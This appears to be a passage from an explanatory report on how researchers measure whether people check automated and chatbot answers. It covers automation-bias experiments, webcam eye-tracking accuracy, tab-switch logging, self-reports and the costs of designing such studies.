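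Researchers can't easily collect more missed errors by making the aid fail repeatedly, because people who notice one failure may behave differently afterwards. Foroughi and colleagues found that trust fell among participants who detected the failures and rose among those who did not. By the second failure, the two groups would differ in their experience of the aid as well as in how they originally monitored it.

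The ceiling effect in the life-support simulation makes prediction even harder. The prescribing students had also been told to check, but they opened far fewer references, so their checking could vary more from person to person.

People's past checking can predict something only if they check fairly consistently. The prescribing students were consistent in whether they checked at all. Thirty-four of the 120 opened at least one reference in all six scenarios, and 11 never opened any. If every student had had the same 64.7% chance of opening a reference in each scenario, we would expect about nine to open one every time and fewer than one never to open any.

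They were less consistent in how long they spent on the references. According to Lyell and colleagues, differences between students accounted for 23% of the variation in the share of time spent on references. If we average this share over k earlier scenarios, its expected correlation with the share in the next one is

r = 0.23 / √(0.23 + 0.77/k)

The correlation between students' past and future checking is 0.23 after one scenario and 0.44 after 18, and it can never exceed 0.48. These figures may be too low, because some of the variation came from differences between the scenarios, and people repeating the same task might be more consistent. They also cover only scenarios in which students opened a reference. Predicting missed errors is harder than predicting checking, because students who check can still miss errors.

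Skill can make the association between checking and catching errors look stronger or weaker than the effect of checking. A conscientious student may open more references and also know more about medicines, which would exaggerate the benefit of opening them. But a knowledgeable student may recognise a dangerous prescription without looking anything up. With the alerts off, students caught the danger in 43% of the scenarios in which they had not opened its reference. To separate skill from checking, researchers could first test how well each person does the task without the aid, then compare people with similar scores.

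### Does making people check more prevent errors?

Lyell and colleagues consider it very likely that reduced verification caused errors in their experiment. Each student worked under all three alert conditions, in random order, so we can reasonably conclude that wrong alerts made students open the reference for the dangerous medicine less often and miss the danger more often. But we can't conclude from this that students missed the danger because they hadn't opened the reference.

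We can estimate how much of the increase in errors the unopened references could explain. Compared with scenarios without alerts, wrong alerts reduced the share of students opening the reference by 32 percentage points and raised omission errors by 30 points. With the alerts off, the error rate was 22 points lower among students who opened the reference. If opening it caused that whole difference, the lost openings would account for

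0.32 × 22 = 7 points

of the increase. With wrong alerts, the difference was 37 points, which would give 12. Either way, most of the 30-point increase has another explanation. With wrong alerts, students who opened the reference missed the danger more often than before, and students who didn't open it recognised the danger less often by themselves. The missing alert may have reassured both groups. Getting students to open references as often as they did without alerts would therefore have undone less than half of the harm.

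In the life-support simulation, the best evidence that checking prevents missed errors is that students who had seen AFIRA fail at the start checked more and missed fewer final errors. The early failure reduced missed errors, but it may have done so partly by making students read more attentively and reject diagnoses more readily, so the experiment can't show how much the extra clicks contributed.

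In their account of the original prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues write that interventions against automation bias, including training people about it and prompting them to verify, have had little success. If a prompt fails to reduce errors, researchers need a process measure to find out why. People may have ignored the prompt, or they may have opened more raw data without benefiting, as may have happened with the recruiters who read a warning about errors.

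A more direct test would require a random half of the participants to open the necessary data before accepting an output, and leave the choice to the others. If people required to open the reference for a flagged medicine made errors as often as the students who chose to open it, commission errors would fall from 65% to 46%. For an 80% chance of detecting this fall, researchers would need about 103 people in each group, with one false alert per person. In the life-support simulation, where about one student in eight missed the final error, they would need about 340 trained students in each group to detect a halving of the miss rate.

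Everyone in the compulsory group would have a sampling completeness of 100%, so researchers would need recall questions or the time spent on each reading to find out who had only clicked through the data.

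## Cost and validity in generative AI studies

Reichenbach and colleagues paid their 88 participants €70 each in 2010. At that rate, an experiment with two groups of 340 trained students would cost €47,600 in participant payments. Studies of language models are usually much cheaper because participants don't have to learn to run a life-support system first.

| | Reichenbach and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Villavicencio and colleagues |
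|---|---|---|---|
| Task | life-support simulation | chatbot with planted errors | medical answers online |
| Participants | 88 | 77 | 192 |
| Time each | about 5 to 7 hours over three days | 1.5 hours | 23.8 minutes |
| Pay each | €70 | $25 | $4.76 |
| Total pay | €6,160 | $1,925 | $914 |

Hourly pay was about 10 to 17 euros or dollars in all three studies, so most of the difference in cost comes from the time each person needed. Training and testing took nearly five hours in the life-support study.

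The cheapest study also produced the most decisions about wrong outputs. Each of the 192 people judged four wrong answers, at $1.19 per judgment, while the final wrong diagnosis in the simulation cost €70 per student. The $914 covers only the people whose data Villavicencio and colleagues kept. They recruited 275 people and excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks. If those 83 also received the full fee, the total was $1,309.

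Besides the cost of pay, these studies take work to analyze. Once a task analysis exists, a short program can count the necessary readings a person opened. Without such a list, Liu and colleagues trained 18 neural networks to compress their logs, then examined 20 typical sequences from each of the 54 clusters they kept, or 1,080 in all.

Logging also takes away some of participants' privacy. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) studied whether people use language models to fill in online surveys. Their consent form explained that they would record IP addresses, typing, clicks and mouse movements. It is right to tell participants this, but those who know their clicks are being recorded may check more than they would at home.

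### Can a webcam show which line someone is reading?

Webcams seem to offer gaze data without the cost of a laboratory. In *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading*, Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues (2026) describe a high-precision tracker as a substantial investment for many researchers, though cheaper than a brain scanner. A hypothetical €30,000 tracker used in 20 studies would add €1,500 to the cost of each. WebGazer, a widely used webcam program, is free, while the experiment platform Labvanced requires a paid licence.

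Webcams also save time. Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, tested about 600 people at home in 36 hours. The same 14-minute sessions would have taken about 140 hours on one laboratory tracker, even without breaks.

An eye tracker's accuracy is how close the recorded gaze is to the true position, and its precision is how closely repeated measurements agree. To help judge whether the data are good enough, the table compares average errors with a line spacing of 0.65 cm, which is typical for text on a web page, viewed from 60 cm.

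| Tracker | Average error | Error in lines of text |
|---|---|---|
| EyeLink 1000 Plus, in a laboratory | 0.46° (0.5 cm) | 0.7 |
| Labvanced, webcam in a laboratory | 1.45° (1.5 cm) | 2.3 |
| Chiasm, webcam at home | 2.4 cm at first, 3.8 cm later | 3.7, then 5.8 |
| WebGazer, webcam at home | 4.5 cm at first, 6.2 cm later | 6.9, then 9.5 |

The later figures for Chiasm and WebGazer come from a test after three minutes of a game that encouraged people to move their heads. Belopolsky and Perdreau founded the company that sells Chiasm, and the company paid for the study. Their result for WebGazer is close to the 4.17° its developers reported, which suggests they treated the rival program fairly. Still, reading a chatbot's answer for several minutes is more like the later test than the one that produced the 2.4 cm figure emphasised in the paper's abstract.

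A gaze recording can be steady but inaccurate. WebGazer's recorded gaze moved less from one sample to the next than Chiasm's (0.8 cm compared with 1.3 cm), but it was further from the target.

None of these webcam systems can reliably show which line of ordinary text a person is reading, or whether they looked at a citation mark, which may be only a few millimetres wide. Even the laboratory tracker's average error is larger than that. Researchers would need bigger marks with space around them, but bigger marks might attract more clicks.

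Serrano-Carot and colleagues made webcam tracking of reading possible by using 60-point type. At that size, a sentence of about 12 words filled the screen with three or four lines, so a 200-word answer would need about 17 screens. They recorded the same readers with Labvanced's webcam tracker and an EyeLink at the same time. In the webcam data, readers skipped the word of interest on first reading 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 18% to 22% in the EyeLink data. A researcher relying on the webcam would conclude that many people never looked at a word they had read.

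Webcams can still measure looks at large areas. If an answer fills the left half of a laptop screen 30 cm wide and its source fills the right half, the middle of each half is 7.5 cm from the dividing line. That is about twice Chiasm's later average error, so the data should usually show whether a person is looking at the answer or the source.

Studies with noisier measurements also need more participants. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026), a review of webcam studies, reports effects 40% to 60% as large as those in the laboratory. If these are standardised effects, meaning differences divided by the variation between people, a webcam study needs roughly three to six times as many participants as a laboratory study to detect them.

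Serrano-Carot and colleagues excluded anyone wearing glasses, and glasses increased Chiasm's later error from 3.7 to 5.0 cm. *EasyEyes* mentions that an external high-resolution webcam can reduce the error to 1.5°, but this limits a study to people willing to obtain and install one. Researchers who save video of participants' faces to analyse later need specific consent, whereas WebGazer and Labvanced process the images on the participant's own computer.

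### Experiments that encourage or discourage checking

Clicks are cheaper to record than gaze and easier to interpret, but an experiment can change how often people click. Villavicencio and colleagues acknowledge that the search panel beside every medical answer may have drawn attention to verification. After each answer, participants also had to say whether they had relied on the AI, the links or their own search, which reminded them that they could check. Because the questions came in random order, comparing the first answer with later ones would give some idea of how much the reminder affected checking.

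Asking people to judge an answer's accuracy probably has a stronger effect, because it makes checking part of the task. Researchers can instead ask for a practical decision, such as whether to take a medicine, and let people decide whether to check.

Excluding people who fail attention checks can also raise the measured rate of checking, because people who skim instructions may also skim answers. Suppose the 192 people who remained in the medical study searched for 30% of answers, and the 83 excluded people would have searched for none. The rate for everyone recruited would then be 21%.

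Low stakes have the opposite effect. If the $4.76 was a fixed fee, a person who took the average time earned $12 an hour, while someone who spent ten more minutes checking earned $8.45. Checking takes time at home too, but a person there may be deciding about their own health. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in which a quarter described checking more or less depending on the consequences of an error.

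Researchers can give participants a stronger reason to check by paying for correct answers. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, opening a source was worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer was worth about nine and a half minutes of a person's time. At $12 an hour, that means a bonus of at least $1.90 per correct answer. For eight questions, this could add $15.20 to a $4.76 fee. Liu and colleagues used a cheaper incentive, warning participants that they might earn less if they didn't take the experiment seriously. But this gives people a reason to look busy, whether or not they find errors.

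Studies need more answers when people rarely check. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the click rate from 30% to 15%, researchers need about 120 answers in each group. To detect a fall from 2% to 1%, they need about 2,300, and more if each person contributes several answers. Researchers therefore have a reason to encourage checking by using difficult questions and visible search tools, but this makes the rates less typical of everyday use.

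Villavicencio and colleagues prepared every response in advance so that all participants saw the same errors, but this meant participants couldn't ask for a better source when a link was broken. Liu and colleagues allowed follow-up questions but told their chatbot to defend its errors, while an ordinary chatbot might withdraw a claim when someone objects. Researchers could fix the first answer and then let people continue with a live model, but they would have to read each conversation to see what evidence the person received.

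### A tab switch is not a source check

A browser extension can't record a search on a phone. It may record that someone left the page, but people leave for many reasons.

Xu and Malkin tested how well tab switching identified people who had probably used a language model to answer a survey. They suspected 46 of 199 participants, based on copying, pasting and participants' own admissions. They then flagged everyone who had switched tabs at least as often as there were open-ended questions. This rule agreed with their suspicions for 79.9% of participants, but its F1 score was only .545, on a scale from 0 (no suspected participants flagged) to 1 (all of them flagged and nobody else).

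These figures imply the following counts.

| | Suspected of using a language model | Not suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Many tab switches | 24 | 18 |
| Few tab switches | 22 | 135 |

The rule missed nearly half of the suspects, and 18 of the 42 people it flagged were not suspects. A rule that flagged nobody would have agreed with the suspicions for 76.9% of participants, almost as many as this rule did. The comparison even favours tab switches, because people normally have to leave the page to fetch the text they paste. Xu and Malkin had no proof of who had used a language model, so they could test the rule only against another imperfect rule.

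Tab switches are at least as ambiguous as a measure of verification. Someone who switches away from a chatbot's medical answer may be reading a hospital's website, replying to a friend or asking a second chatbot. The second chatbot is also an automated aid, so its agreement would be weak evidence that the first was right.

Other common measures separated the suspects from the other participants no better. The suspects clicked the mouse about as often as the others (71.8 and 69.1 times on average). Their median time was longer (607 seconds compared with 372), though not statistically significantly so. Removing the fastest participants would therefore not have removed the suspects.

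Participants may also cause missing log entries. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for one group, 13.7% of that group's responses had no keystroke data, while the other groups had no missing data. They suspect these participants altered or switched off the recording script. A researcher who treated missing data as zero activity would misread such a log.

### What people say they check

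Asking people about their checking could fill some of these gaps, such as whether they used a phone, but they may not remember or may not want to say. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 participants on Prolific, a recruitment website, admitted to using a language model, although the logs gave reason to suspect five of them.

People may instead overreport checking, because they like to appear careful. In the medical study, reports and logs differed for searches as well as for links. Participants who saw no uncertainty scores said their own internet search had informed about 53% of their decisions. In the logs, the figure for searches was 30% to 34%, depending on whether we use the paper's table or its text. Some participants may have exaggerated, and others may have searched in another window or read the results in the panel without clicking on one.

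Answers to general questions about habits are even harder to compare with logs. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 38% of people who used language models said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment, 61% of participants never opened a link, and only 15% opened one whenever they could.

These groups answered different questions in different settings, so the gap does not measure dishonesty. Ryser and colleagues also count comparing an answer with one's own knowledge as verification, and such a comparison leaves no log entry. But some of their participants claimed to verify everything and also admitted that they accepted summaries uncritically. Others lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of a false answer. The researchers therefore suggest comparing such surveys with chat logs.

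People's own accounts are more useful for explaining behaviour that a log has already recorded. In the medical study, 21 participants who saw uncertainty scores did not verify the answers. Some said they trusted the AI, while others thought its answer already covered what they needed, a difference that a log would not show.

### From GPT-4o mini to more accurate systems

Villavicencio and colleagues used answers from GPT-4o mini, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-4. Newer systems make fewer mistakes on many tasks, so the rates in these experiments may not apply to people who use newer systems.

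The measures are just as ambiguous whichever model generated the answer. Experiments with planted errors remain useful, because researchers can put the same false claim into an answer from any model. But they can't easily reproduce the experience of someone who has received hundreds of correct answers and expects another.

Users of an accurate chatbot rarely see it fail, so they may resemble the students in the life-support simulation who saw no early failure, and who checked less and missed more errors. These chatbot users may also get fewer warnings from broken links. But a longer run of correct diagnoses did not significantly change how many students missed the final error, so the simulation gives no direct evidence that checking keeps falling as successes accumulate.

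Less checking does not necessarily mean more harm. If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and its users come to trust it so much that they miss 80% of errors instead of 40%, they will miss 8 errors in 1,000 answers instead of 40. By the cost rule, some of the checks they dropped were probably no longer worth the time. But this comparison assumes the errors are equally serious. Users could be worse off if the remaining errors concern a medicine's dose and the earlier ones concerned its approval date.

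### Choosing measures for a cited medical answer

Suppose researchers want to know how many people verify a cited medical answer, and why some who open the source still miss an error. They ask each participant whether a nine-year-old may take a certain medicine. Half of the participants see a chatbot answer that wrongly gives the minimum age as 6. The page it cites gives the age as 12, in a section that readers must click to open. The other half see a correct version of the answer. The medicine is real, so participants can look it up elsewhere, and everyone learns the correct age before leaving.

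The basic study costs $240, which pays 200 people $12 an hour for six minutes each. The table shows how much each measure would add. The costs exclude programming, recruitment fees and analysis, and the webcam figure assumes five minutes of setup.

| Measure | What it adds | What it leaves open | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | who accepted the wrong age | whether they checked | none |
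| Log of the link and section | who brought the evidence on to the screen | whether they took it in | none |
| Time with the section open | who closed it too soon to read it | why others took longer | none |
| Recall question after the decision (20 seconds) | who can report the age on the page | whether the others failed to notice it or forgot it | $13 |
| Question about other sources (10 seconds) | phone searches and prior knowledge | whether the account is true | $7 |
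| Webcam gaze | whether they looked at the answer or the source | which line they read | $200 |
| Laboratory eye tracker, 30 people for 45 minutes | which part of the section they looked at | what people do at home | £300 at Serrano-Carot and colleagues' rate of pay, plus the tracker and at least 22 hours of staff time |

I would use the first five, for $260 in total. The recall question has to come after the decision, or people would know what to look for. A webcam would add little, because the log already records when the section is open and a webcam can't show whether someone read the line with the age.

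The $200 would be better spent on more participants. If a quarter of people open the source, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, about 25 of the 100 who see the wrong age will open it. If half of those 25 can report the correct age afterwards, the margin of error for that share is about 20 percentage points. At $1.30 per person, $200 pays for another 153 people. If the researchers plan for these extra participants from the start and assign them all to see the wrong age, about 63 people will open the source, and the margin falls to about 12 points.
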